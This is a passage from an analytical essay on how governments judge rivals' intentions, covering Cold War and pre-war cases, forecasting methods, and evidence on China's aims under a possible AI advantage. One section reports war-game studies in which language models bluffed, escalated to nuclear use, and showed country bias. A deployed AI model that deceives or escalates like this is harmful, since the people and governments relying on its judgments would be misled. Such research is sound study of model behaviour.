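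Mastro's point about how intentions develop is also a reason to watch how rivals treat each other during the race. A government that won after years of sabotage and war scares would probably have detailed plans for disabling its rivals, and officials whose careers depended on those plans. If it had instead exchanged inspectors with its rival, it would have fewer such plans ready and know more about whether it needed them.

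## How well governments have judged their rivals' intentions

An observer applying Bayes' rule to a rival's intentions must still decide which evidence to use. Yarhi-Milo studied how governments have made that choice, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials. The research covers American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency (1977–80) and Ronald Reagan's second term (1985–88), and British views of Nazi Germany (1934–39).

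### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

One explanation of how states judge a rival's intentions is that they watch its military capabilities and grow more suspicious when it builds up its forces. Another is that they watch for actions that would demand too much sacrifice from a state with different aims, such as invading a weaker country, withdrawing from one or joining a binding institution. Yarhi-Milo proposed a third explanation, selective attention, in which leaders give most weight to evidence that fits their existing beliefs and to vivid experiences, especially meetings with the rival's leader. Intelligence agencies, in this account, rely on whatever they are best at measuring, usually weapons.

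Yarhi-Milo first checked whether assessments changed when each explanation would predict. With an arms treaty, for example, they should change when the rival scraps its missiles if capabilities matter most, but when it signs if costly actions matter most. Since two things can change together by coincidence, Yarhi-Milo also looked for the reasons officials gave at the time.

Carter's advisers rarely cited Soviet weapons as a reason for their judgments of Soviet intentions. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out the Soviet military build-up, although mentioning it would have helped Brzezinski's hawkish case. Brzezinski came to see Soviet intervention in Ethiopia as part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw it as opportunism.

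Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, when he decided the Soviets were expansionist. His reasons were partly personal. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and believed they understood each other, so he took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Even after the invasion, Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

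American intelligence agencies also disagreed with one another in those years. The CIA considered the Soviet Union opportunistic and the military agencies considered it expansionist, but they all inferred its intentions from its strength. The agencies that thought the Soviet Union was stronger also thought it was more aggressive.

The gap between leaders and agencies was widest under Reagan. By mid-1988 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had decided that Soviet aims had changed. Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan, and Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed competitive elections. But Reagan also cited his liking for Gorbachev after four summits, and was impressed when people whose names he had privately handed over were allowed to emigrate. Caspar Weinberger, his former defence secretary, dismissed even Gorbachev's largest concessions. In their joint estimates, the intelligence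 agencies treated Gorbachev's policy as a tactic until 1989, and in one published five days after the Berlin Wall fell they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Yarhi-Milo concludes that capabilities explain the agencies' judgements well but the leaders' badly. Costly actions explain some of what leaders thought, but leaders seldom agreed on which actions counted. This is a problem for the theories of reassurance in the previous section, which assume that the other side will notice and understand such actions.

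The evidence has limits. All three cases involve Western democracies judging autocracies, because other governments' archives are mostly closed. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs unsurprisingly counted aircraft. The agencies' reasoning was also partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates as evidence of those intentions.

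Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not ask who was right. Later evidence allows at least a partial answer for some of these judgements and a few others.

### Germany before 1914

Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official with a German mother and a German education, tried to work out Germany's aims from twenty years of diplomatic quarrels. His *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907) offered two explanations. Either Germany wanted to dominate Europe and rule the seas, or it had no such plan and was promoting its trade and culture wherever it could, perhaps under a government that did not really know what it wanted.

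Crowe was more careful with evidence than his reputation suggests. He thought a large navy would make sense for Germany whether it was deliberately seeking supremacy or expanding without a clear aim. He also saw that Germany's rudeness to Britain was evidence against a master plan, since a patient aggressor would have kept Britain friendly until it was ready to strike. But he argued that Britain did not need to decide which explanation was right, because aimless expansion could turn into a deliberate bid for supremacy at any time, and a Germany that had drifted into dominance would be just as dangerous as one that had planned it. He therefore wanted Britain to accept peaceful German growth, refuse one-sided concessions and build two warships for every German one.

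Thomas Sanderson, a retired head of the Foreign Office, wrote a rebuttal. According to Classics of Strategy, he thought a country that saw every change as a menace was hardly better than one that saw every change as an opportunity.

Historians have not settled which of them was right. Lieber's *The New History of World War I and What It Means* argues from newer evidence that German leaders knowingly provoked war in 1914 to dominate the continent. According to *Bid for world power* (Gestrich and Pogge von Strandmann, 2017), the historian Fritz Fischer had put the main responsibility on Germany in the 1960s, and many of his views were mainstream by the mid-1970s. But an H-Diplo/ISSF essay describes Marc Trachtenberg's evidence that Russian and French leaders also thought in terms of preventive war. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, from 1914-1918-online, calls each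 consensus on the subject fragile and short-lived.

Even if Lieber is right about 1914, Germany may not have had a plan in 1907. Intentions can form in seven years, as Crowe allowed. One of his smaller predictions failed. He expected Germany to hesitate before starting another quarrel after it met firm resistance over Morocco in 1906, but in 1911 it sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir and started a second crisis over the country.

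Crowe's advice may also have affected what Germany did. Some historians think he foresaw the conflict, and others think he helped cause it by encouraging hostility to Germany. Nobody can observe how Germany would have treated a more trusting Britain, and the same problem arises whenever a government acts on its estimate of a rival's intentions.

### Germany in the 1930s

British errors about Hitler are easier to identify. In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, returned from meeting Hitler convinced that he was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Chamberlain told the cabinet that he had some personal influence over Hitler, and believed that Hitler wanted to unite Germans, not to dominate Europe. Captured German records show otherwise. According to Colonel Friedrich Hossbach's record of a meeting in November 1937, Hitler told his commanders that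 he meant to take Austria and Czechoslovakia, and that Germany must win its living space by 1943–45 at the latest.

Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had decided by mid-1934 that Hitler would soon try to expand in Eastern Europe. He relied heavily on what Germans said and wrote in public, which signalling theorists would mostly call cheap talk. Vansittart was right, but he had distrusted Germany from the start, and an observer who always expects the worst will be right whenever the threat is real. Weinberger took much the same approach to Gorbachev and was wrong.

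The British chiefs of staff made a different mistake. They assumed that Hitler would not risk war until his forces were ready by British standards, which in April 1938 they estimated would not be before January 1942. He attacked Poland in September 1939. British planners also exaggerated the damage that German bombers could do to London. The government therefore underestimated what Hitler wanted and overestimated what he could do, and both errors made concessions look more sensible.

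Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted their impressions of a rival leader they had met in person. Chamberlain was wrong about Hitler, and Reagan was right about Gorbachev. Two cases are too few to show how often such impressions are right, but they do show that a leader's confidence in an impression is weak evidence of its accuracy.

### The Soviet Union and Team B

American analysts had underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s critics suspected them of complacency. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, gave several groups of outside experts access to secret files and let them write competing estimates. The best-known group, usually called Team B, dealt with Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it.

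Team B argued that the CIA had counted weapons and neglected Soviet history and doctrine. Yarhi-Milo's later findings suggest this criticism was fair. But Team B also concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and some of its supporting claims were badly wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B* (1993) reports that the group expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was about 235. The group also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might already have been deployed. If analysts treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment in this way, no observation can lower their estimate.

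Better evidence about Soviet thinking came from interviews that the Pentagon contractor BDM held with Soviet officers, analysts and weapons designers around the time their country collapsed. BDM completed the resulting study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, in 1995, and Burr and Savranskaya published it in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The study's director, Hines, compares the testimony with declassified American estimates in a doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995).

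According to these witnesses, Soviet leaders did not think they could survive a nuclear war. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win one even if it struck first. During an exercise in 1972, officers told Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When they asked him to press a button, he trembled and wanted to know whether this was definitely an exercise. Burr and Savranskaya note that such testimony contradicts Pipes's claim that Soviet leaders did not regard nuclear war as mutual suicide.

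The Soviet Union sought superiority in missile numbers, as Team B believed, but the witnesses said it did so because it feared falling behind. Part of the build-up also had domestic causes. Missile factories delivered more weapons than the armed forces had requested, and their managers resisted cuts because workers would lose their jobs. American analysts who attributed the whole build-up to strategy therefore overestimated Soviet aggressiveness.

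BDM also found that American analysts, who had overestimated how much Soviet leaders wanted to attack, had underestimated what they might do when frightened. American officials came to think the Soviet Union was unlikely to strike first if it believed an American attack was coming. But Soviet commanders had considered such a strike, and in a crisis the misunderstanding could have led Washington to take a step that provoked one.

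Soviet officials misread the United States in turn. They noticed that American missile silos were close together and poorly protected, and inferred that the missiles were meant for a surprise attack, since they would not survive one. Their fear had some basis, because American war plans included striking first on clear warning of a Soviet attack.

These interviews are weaker evidence than minutes written at the time, because retired officers forget things and have reasons to make their side look defensive. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded by its account of the missile industry.

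Politburo records opened after the Cold War show that Soviet leaders refused Afghan requests for troops in March 1979. They sent troops that December largely because they feared losing Afghanistan and suspected its new ruler, Hafizullah Amin, of turning towards Washington. These defensive motives did not make the invasion any less brutal, but Vance had judged them more accurately than Carter.

### Methods for reducing the errors

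Most of the methods for reducing such errors try to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too early. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed the best-known one, analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list all the plausible explanations, set them against the evidence in a table, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, which need not be the one with the most in its favour. Crowe's reasoning in 1907 fits this format quite well:

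| Evidence | Germany has a plan to dominate Europe | Germany has no settled plan |
|---|---|---|
| It is building a large navy | Consistent | Consistent |
| Patriots call for expansion | Consistent | Consistent |
| Its statesmen deny hostile aims | Consistent | Consistent |
| It keeps quarrelling with Britain | Inconsistent, since a planner would keep Britain friendly | Consistent |

Three of the four rows look alarming but don't help us choose between the explanations. The last row favours the view that Germany had no plan, but only if German leaders were competent enough to hide a plan if they had one.

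Heuer's method has performed poorly in trials. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested intelligence analysts on an invented problem for which the correct probabilities could be calculated. Analysts who had trained in the method and used it were slightly less accurate than those who had not. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how 50 analysts worked. The trained analysts skipped some of the method's steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed.

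A simple statistical correction did much better in the 2018 trial. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it would not have helped much in 1988, when the American agencies all made the same mistake about Gorbachev.

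Another method is to decide in advance which events would change the estimate. In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he would doubt Germany's aggressive intentions towards Britain unless Germany broke the naval agreement of 1935. Hitler renounced it in April 1939, six weeks after occupying Prague. Chamberlain chose a better test in March 1938, when he said that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would be contrary to Hitler's policy. He admitted his mistake when Hitler seized the country, but by then it was too late to save it.

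Fixed indicators can also create false alarms. From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers abroad to look for signs of a planned nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices and unusual purchases of blood. Such indicators are useful only if observers know how often they appear when nothing is wrong. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe in them.

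Red teams argue against the prevailing view or imagine the situation as the rival sees it. Team B shows how much a red team's conclusions depend on who is chosen for it. Its members were picked because they already took a harder view than the CIA, and no third group argued that the CIA was too suspicious. Appointing someone to disagree may not be enough. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when one only played the part. However, they tested problem-solving rather than judgments of a rival's intentions, and sincere dissenters can be wrong, as Pipes was.

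Scored forecasts have better support. Forecasters give a probability for an event with a clear outcome and a deadline. The Brier score, a common way to grade these forecasts, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

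*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) analysed four years of forecasting tournaments run for the American intelligence agencies and found that less than an hour of training in probability improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (David Mandel and Alan Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that Canadian analysts had made in intelligence reports, outside any tournament, and found that the analysts had been very accurate and, if anything, too cautious.

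These results mostly concern events whose outcomes were known soon enough to score the forecasts. Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the tournaments, had earlier collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance at around five years. A rival's long-term intentions are harder still to judge, because there may never be an agreed outcome to check forecasts against, as with Germany in 1907.

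### Language models as analysts

Intelligence agencies have begun using language models to help judge rivals' intentions. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a tool that lets analysts question simulated versions of foreign leaders. The agency has not published evidence of how closely the answers match what the real leaders think.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso, Mastro and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models and experts broadly agreed, though the models were sometimes more aggressive. The models' choices did not differ significantly when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A model with that fault could not distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. Newer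 models may not have it, but the same check would be a sensible minimum before relying on a simulated leader.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven AI models behave in foreign policy, using 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others. All were biased by country to some degree, and they often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An analyst who used such a model to predict what Beijing or Washington would do might mistake its bias for a difference between the governments.

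Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three AI models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about each other's beliefs and sometimes bluffed. In nearly all the games, at least one side used nuclear weapons. Real leaders have been far more reluctant to do so, so a model's skill at reasoning about an opponent does not make it a good substitute for a human leader.

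None of these experiments tested whether a model can discover a government's hidden aims. Historical cases could test this, but a model asked about Hitler's intentions in 1938 would usually have been trained on accounts of what he did in 1939. A fairer test would use a model trained only on documents written before the date in question and compare its answers with archives that opened later. Even then there would be few cases, and most would involve the same handful of great powers.

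### Judging a state that nobody can oppose

Forecasters could test their accuracy on smaller questions during an AI race, such as whether a government will admit foreign inspectors to a data centre by a given date. But nobody has a track record of predicting what a government does once it has no rivals.

Governments would probably judge their rivals' intentions over advanced AI much as they have judged them in the past. Intelligence agencies would count chips and data centres, because these can be counted, and infer a rival's aims from the totals. Secrecy would make these judgments worse. Kim's *Assessing China's Intentions* describes an experiment in which Americans tended to judge an imaginary state aggressive when they had no information about its intentions. Presidents would meet, form strong impressions of each other and trust those impressions more than their agencies' reports.

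Crowe avoided the problem by finding a policy that worked whichever explanation was true. It suited Britain in 1907 because Britain could outbuild the German navy, wait to see what Germany did, and oppose it at the first clear sign of danger. Governments facing a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage could not wait, so they would have to adopt such a policy while they could still resist.

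## Evidence on China's intentions

Many American officials and scholars believe that China wants to replace the United States as the world's leading power. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) makes the fullest recent argument that it does not. Kang, Wong and Chan call China a status-quo power that cares more about keeping its regime stable than about changing the world. They argue that China's aims stayed the same while its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. If they are right, that consistency is some of the best available evidence on how still more power would affect China's aims.

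### The Party's own words

Kang and colleagues used software to analyse about 12,000 articles from sources such as the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, along with hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. They traced three expressions: "struggle", "the East is rising and the West is declining", and "no intention to replace the United States". People who fear China often quote the first two as signs of hostile plans. Kang and colleagues found a leadership preoccupied with problems at home. Abroad, it cared about borders, sovereignty and trade, and seldom mentioned leading the world. Almost all of its main concerns predate Xi, going back at least to the nineteenth century.

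The government also denies wanting to export its system. In December 2017 Xi told a meeting of foreign political parties in Beijing that China would not export its model or ask other countries to copy it. Two months earlier, he had told the Party congress that China offered "a new option" to countries that wanted to develop quickly and stay independent. These statements are compatible, since a government can hope others will copy its system without planning to force them to.

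Several critics object to relying on official texts. In one of four critical letters that the journal published in 2026, Gruffydd-Jones writes that these texts show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that Chinese schools teach children the same message, so it is at least what the government wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answers that a government need not believe what it teaches.

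Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the article, argues that a message repeated to 1.4 billion people becomes a constraint, because contradicting it would hurt leaders politically. The Party's history suggests that this harm can be small. In the 1950s the Party taught people to admire the Soviet Union as an elder brother, and a decade later to despise it. It denounced American imperialism for more than twenty years before Mao Zedong welcomed Richard Nixon to Beijing.

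A reader's comment under the same post points out that rising empires have rarely said they wanted hegemony. They talked about protecting trade, recovering lost land or, in Japan's case, freeing Asia from Western imperialism. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* argues that Beijing now presents itself as a predictable status-quo power to divide the United States from its allies. If a restrained China would publish such moderate texts 95 per cent of the time and an ambitious China 90 per cent, a reader who starts with a 0.5 probability that China is ambitious should lower it only to 0.49 after reading them.

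Taiwan also makes it hard to call China a "status quo" power. Kang and colleagues list Taiwan, with Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang, among the places that the rest of the region has agreed are Chinese. But Taiwan governs itself, and Japan has only said that it understands and respects Beijing's claim. A state that wants to take control of Taiwan is revisionist about territory, even if its claim is old.

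Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, reads Party texts very differently. In *The Long Game* (2021), he checks leaders' speeches, Party documents and officials' memoirs against what China bought, built and joined. Doshi concludes that the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse convinced Party leaders that the United States was their main threat. At first they tried to blunt American power quietly, following Deng Xiaoping's guideline of hiding capabilities and biding time. After the 2008 financial crisis, Hu Jintao told Chinese diplomats to "actively accomplish something", and China began building its own order in Asia. Around 2017, after Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election seemed to show the West in decline, China extended the effort to the rest of the world.

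China's navy is one of Doshi's better examples. For years China bought submarines, mines and missiles, which could keep American ships away from its coast, and put off building aircraft carriers, which could control distant waters. It turned to carriers after 2008. This fits a plan to expand once it was safe, but a frightened country with a growing budget and more trade to protect might have bought the same ships in the same order. Doshi's evidence is stronger than a count of phrases because it compares what China said with what it bought. But it is mostly evidence that China wants to displace the United States, which it could do without changing any country's form of government.

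Minran Liu's *We want to know what China wants*, in Pearls and Irritations, reports that Doshi, in one of the critical letters, accuses Kang and colleagues of picking convenient evidence and treating silence as proof. Liu asks in return what evidence would persuade the people who expect Chinese domination that they are wrong; if hardly anything would, they have assumed their conclusion.

In their book on Xi's political thought, Tsang and Cheung (2024) find that Xi's first priority is keeping his hold on power and his second is China's rise to global pre-eminence. They agree with Kang and colleagues about the first priority but not the second. Rudd, in *The World According to Xi Jinping*, adds that Xi ended a long period in which Chinese leaders governed pragmatically and paid little attention to ideology. Conclusions about Deng's China may therefore not apply to Xi's.

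Chinese scholars tend to see the United States as the country with the larger ambitions. In the title of a 2019 essay in the Chinese magazine *World Knowledge*, An Gang claims that the real revisionist state is not on the western side of the Pacific. Da Wei of Tsinghua University, quoted in Kuo's *What Does China Want?* (2025), thinks China lacks both a strong appetite for the leading role that Trump's America is giving up and the capability to fill it. The lack of capability makes the lack of appetite harder to interpret, because people often lose interest in what they cannot have. Scholars in China also write under censorship, so their agreement with official policy is weak evidence that the policy is sincere.

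### Borders, bases and wars

Panickssery (2026) argues that, judging by its conduct, a victorious China would be unlikely to overthrow Western governments. China has only one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It has settled most of its land borders peacefully, often taking the smaller share of the disputed land.

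There is good evidence for the claim about borders. Using Chinese sources, M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China offered compromises in 17, usually accepting less than half of the territory. Its land borders with India and Bhutan remain unsettled. Termine and Natalizia, in *China may be challenging the US-led international order*, find that China fought no war between 1989 and 2019 and made no new territorial claims. Japan made 13 new claims before 1941. But Termine and Natalizia also count 20 confrontations short of war in which China was the side seeking change.

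Some of Panickssery's other figures are wrong or doubtful. The essay puts American foreign aid at 1.2 per cent of GDP, but it was about 0.25 per cent of national income in 2023. The 1.2 per cent figure is close to aid's share of the federal budget. The figure of over 700 American bases abroad is a high estimate, and the Congressional Research Service counted 128 in 2024. Either total is far above China's, even counting the naval base at Ream in Cambodia, which China paid to expand and where its warships have stayed for long periods. China spends only an estimated 1.7 per cent of GDP on its military, but its economy is so large that this is still the world's second-largest military budget.

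The essay's broadest claim is that China has never attacked a country it did not border. Readers pointed out that Zheng He's fleet fought in Sri Lanka in the fifteenth century. One added that the claim would prove little even if true, because a state can conquer much of the world one neighbour at a time. China borders fourteen countries by land, and since 1949 it has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam.

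Weakness could also explain much of China's restraint, since for most of its modern history it had no navy able to fight across an ocean. Panickssery concedes that a European in 1895 would have been wrong to dismiss the United States on similar grounds, and that the objection rests on a general view of how powerful countries behave. China now has more warships than any other country, so its conduct over the next few years will be better evidence of its intentions than the past fifty years have been.

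The evidence since 2000 supports both sides. Denny Roy, writing in Asia Times, accepts that China's territorial claims have grown only modestly, most notably in Bhutan, but says they were already so vast that it hardly needed new ones. China now enforces its claims more forcefully. It has built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, harassed foreign ships there, put more military pressure on Taiwan, and regularly sent government ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. According to one of the 2026 letters, Kang and colleagues seriously overlook such clashes.

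In September 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018, according to American officials, China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them. Its promises of restraint have therefore been unreliable in at least one place where it was much stronger than its neighbours. China also rejected a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal that its claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis.

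Ketian Zhang's *China's Gambit* (2023) argues that Beijing decides whether to coerce other countries by weighing the need to look resolute against the economic harm and hostility it would face. On this account, a decisive strategic advantage would lead China to coerce more often even if its aims never changed, because the harm would be smaller and the hostility easier to ignore. China's list of claims has stayed steady since 2000, which suggests that a dominant China would try to get everything on it. The steady list is weaker evidence that China would then stop, because the United States could have opposed any new demand throughout those years.

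### Subjects and small neighbours

China's treatment of people it already controls gives some idea of how it behaves when nobody can stop it. In Xinjiang, from 2017, the authorities detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims, often for ordinary religious practice, and made Mandarin the main language of schooling. In Hong Kong, China left the courts, newspapers and opposition parties largely alone for two decades after 1997. After mass protests in 2019, it imposed a national security law, and it later restricted elections to candidates it considered patriots.

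China's official plans for Taiwan also offer less autonomy than they once did. In white papers in 1993 and 2000, Beijing promised not to send troops or administrators to the island after unification. It left that promise out of the 2022 white paper. A government that expected to win more easily might well offer less, although the unrest in Hong Kong could also explain the change.

Beijing regards all these places as its own and fears losing them, so its conduct there may exaggerate what it would demand of France or Brazil. Mongolia is a better comparison. It is a poor democracy of about three and a half million people that borders only China and Russia and once belonged to the Qing empire. China tolerates its elections and free press. But when the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016, Beijing suspended loan talks and put new fees on Mongolian goods crossing the border. Within weeks, Mongolia's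 foreign minister said the government would not invite him again.

Stalin treated Finland in a similar way. Roy writes that most of the region has to fear "Finlandization", in which Beijing would acquire a veto over its neighbours' policies. Russia also competes for influence in Mongolia, so China may be gentler there than it would be without a rival. Still, Mongolia suggests one answer to Liu's question about evidence. If Beijing started telling weak neighbours which parties could stand for election, the case for limited aims would be much weaker.

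### Ideology since Mao

Panickssery also argues that China has no tradition of crusading for its beliefs overseas, and quotes Henry Kissinger's view that American exceptionalism is missionary while China "does not proselytize". The historian Melvyn Leffler similarly writes that present-day China "has no universalist ideology to sell" (quoted in The Nation's *Cold War Nostalgia Fuels a Dangerous New Anti-China Consensus*).

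Mao's government armed or trained communist rebels in Burma, Thailand and Malaya, and backed the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, so Panickssery's claim that China has never tried to overthrow a foreign government by covert means is false. In 1973 China spent about 7 per cent of its state budget on foreign aid, although most Chinese people were desperately poor. Julia Lovell, whose history of Maoism is quoted in Harper's (2020), thinks people outside China, especially in the West, have only a vague sense of how far Mao's ideas spread.

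China was much weaker under Mao than it is now, yet it did far more to spread revolution, which is evidence against the view that weakness explains its restraint. Its leaders' beliefs changed after his death, and the effort to spread revolution mostly ended while the country was growing stronger, though a later leader could revive it.

Jo and Weiss (2026), in *The Ideology Trap*, offer a way to describe such changes by separating an ideology's content, meaning whether a state thinks its principles suit everyone, from how widely the state promotes them. They compare the Soviet Union under Stalin and Brezhnev with China under Deng and Xi, and show that a state can change how it promotes its ideology while keeping its underlying commitments. They conclude that today's China differs from the Soviet Union in important ways. "Socialism with Chinese characteristics", the Party's name for its system,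 is by definition specific to one country, so wanting to impose it on everyone would require new doctrine as well as new power.

### Speech, training and surveillance abroad

China interferes with what people in other countries say. Since 2023 the Hong Kong police have offered rewards of HK$1 million for information leading to the arrest of some activists living abroad. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, attributes to the Chinese government more than a fifth of the physical attacks, detentions and deportations of exiles it recorded between 2014 and 2024. Companies have apologised for listing Taiwan as a country. In 2020, while China was restricting Australian exports, its embassy in Canberra gave journalists a list of fourteen grievances that included hostile reporting and the funding of a think tank critical of China.

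Nearly all these demands concern China itself. Beijing wants foreigners to stop criticising it, sheltering its opponents and treating Taiwan as a state, but it seldom seems to mind what they say about their own governments. This is consistent with regime security as its main motive. Even so, if China became the strongest state in the world and could stop newspapers in other countries from discussing it, those countries would not have a free press.

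Training for foreign officials comes closer to spreading a political model. Niva Yau's *A Global South with Chinese Characteristics* (2024) used Chinese Commerce Ministry descriptions of 795 courses offered to foreign officials in 2021 and 2022, and found that even courses on practical subjects often presented authoritarian government as a reason for China's economic success. The Chinese Communist Party also helped pay for a school in Tanzania that trains members of six ruling parties from southern Africa. According to the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025*, China puts Party principles into the official documents of international organisations and its own officials into their leading posts.

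China sells surveillance equipment to many governments too. A 2020 study by the political scientist Sheena Greitens found Chinese systems in at least 80 countries, some of them democracies. In comments in the Strauss Center's *China Sells Its ‘Peaceful China’ Security Strategy to the World* (2025), Greitens argues that by showing off its policing tools and standards, Beijing makes its surveillance state look like a normal public service and sets itself up as the judge of what counts as security.

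In most of these cases the foreign government wanted the course or the cameras, often to stay in power. Providing them could make autocracy more common without China forcing it on anyone. These cases are much better evidence that other governments copy China, and that China helps existing autocrats, than that China plans to convert democracies. A dominant China could use the same trainers and equipment to impose its system, but having them doesn't show that it plans to.

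### A world safe for the Party's rule

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, falls between these two camps. According to APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, Weiss thinks the Party cares most about its own survival and has relied on sovereignty, security and development to stay in power since the late 1970s. The Party watched most other communist regimes collapse and fears that foreign influence could gradually undermine it too. In her view, China's success makes autocracy more viable and China's example more attractive, but its strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world".

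Chinese officials have stated similar priorities. In 2009 Dai Bingguo, then the senior foreign policy official, told American counterparts that China's first core interest was to preserve its basic system and state security. Sovereignty and territorial integrity came second, and economic and social development third. Under Xi's 2014 national security doctrine, all other kinds of security rest on political security, which chiefly means the Party's hold on power.

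Michael Beckley and Hal Brands draw a more alarming conclusion from the same insecurity. In *China's Threat to Global Democracy* they argue that ideology is part of China's grand strategy, as it is of America's. A passage quoted by the John Locke Foundation says that an anxious regime in a world led by liberals wants its form of government "not just protected but privileged". Roy adds that fear for the regime has caused aggression before and may have been the crucial reason Mao decided to fight in Korea in 1950.

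Weiss's account does not lead to a simple forecast of what China would do if nobody could threaten the Party's rule. Beijing would have less to fear from foreign governments, and so less reason to undermine them. But some of its present restraint also comes from its vulnerability:

| Why Beijing holds back now | What would probably happen after a decisive advantage |
|---|---|
| It fears a war with the United States over Taiwan | This restraint would disappear |
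| It fears sanctions and the loss of foreign markets | This restraint would mostly disappear |
| It needs its neighbours' help against unrest in border regions | It would need less help, so it would have less reason to compromise |
| It sees little need to convert other countries to its system | This restraint could last, unless its leaders changed their minds |

Weiss finds that China limited its support for Russia over Ukraine largely because it feared secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned country, more than it valued solidarity with another autocracy. The third row draws on Fravel, who found that China compromised over territory mostly when its leaders felt insecure at home, for instance after the Tibetan revolt of 1959 and the protests of 1989. They gave up land in return for neighbours' help in controlling the frontier. A government that felt secure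 at home might therefore be less willing to compromise over territory.

Public opinion could push in the same direction. In Weiss's surveys, Chinese respondents are quite hawkish. Vague threats give the government some room to back down, but people disapprove when it talks tough and then does too little. The government can now cite the danger of war as a reason not to act on Taiwan yet, but it would lose that excuse if it had a decisive advantage.

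If Weiss is right about motives, the most likely victims of Chinese dominance are Taiwan, China's rivals in territorial disputes, exiles, and foreigners who criticise the Party. Most other countries could probably keep their elections. This forecast assumes that the Party would eventually feel safe, which is far from certain, because greater power has not made it feel safer so far. Kewalramani (2024), in testimony to a commission of the US Congress, reported a significant change under Xi in how Chinese leaders see dangers at home and abroad. In 2022, when China was stronger than it had been for two centuries, Xi warned the Party congress to prepare for "dangerous storms".

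### Artificial intelligence

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper calling for democracies to lead in AI, describes what the company fears would happen if China led instead. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI might remove that limit. Police in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Chinese exports of such tools have helped other autocrats stifle dissent, and the paper warns that a frontier led by the Communist Party "could dramatically strengthen repression around the world". Anthropic also fears military uses, including drone swarms and the discovery of software flaws that would let China penetrate American infrastructure.

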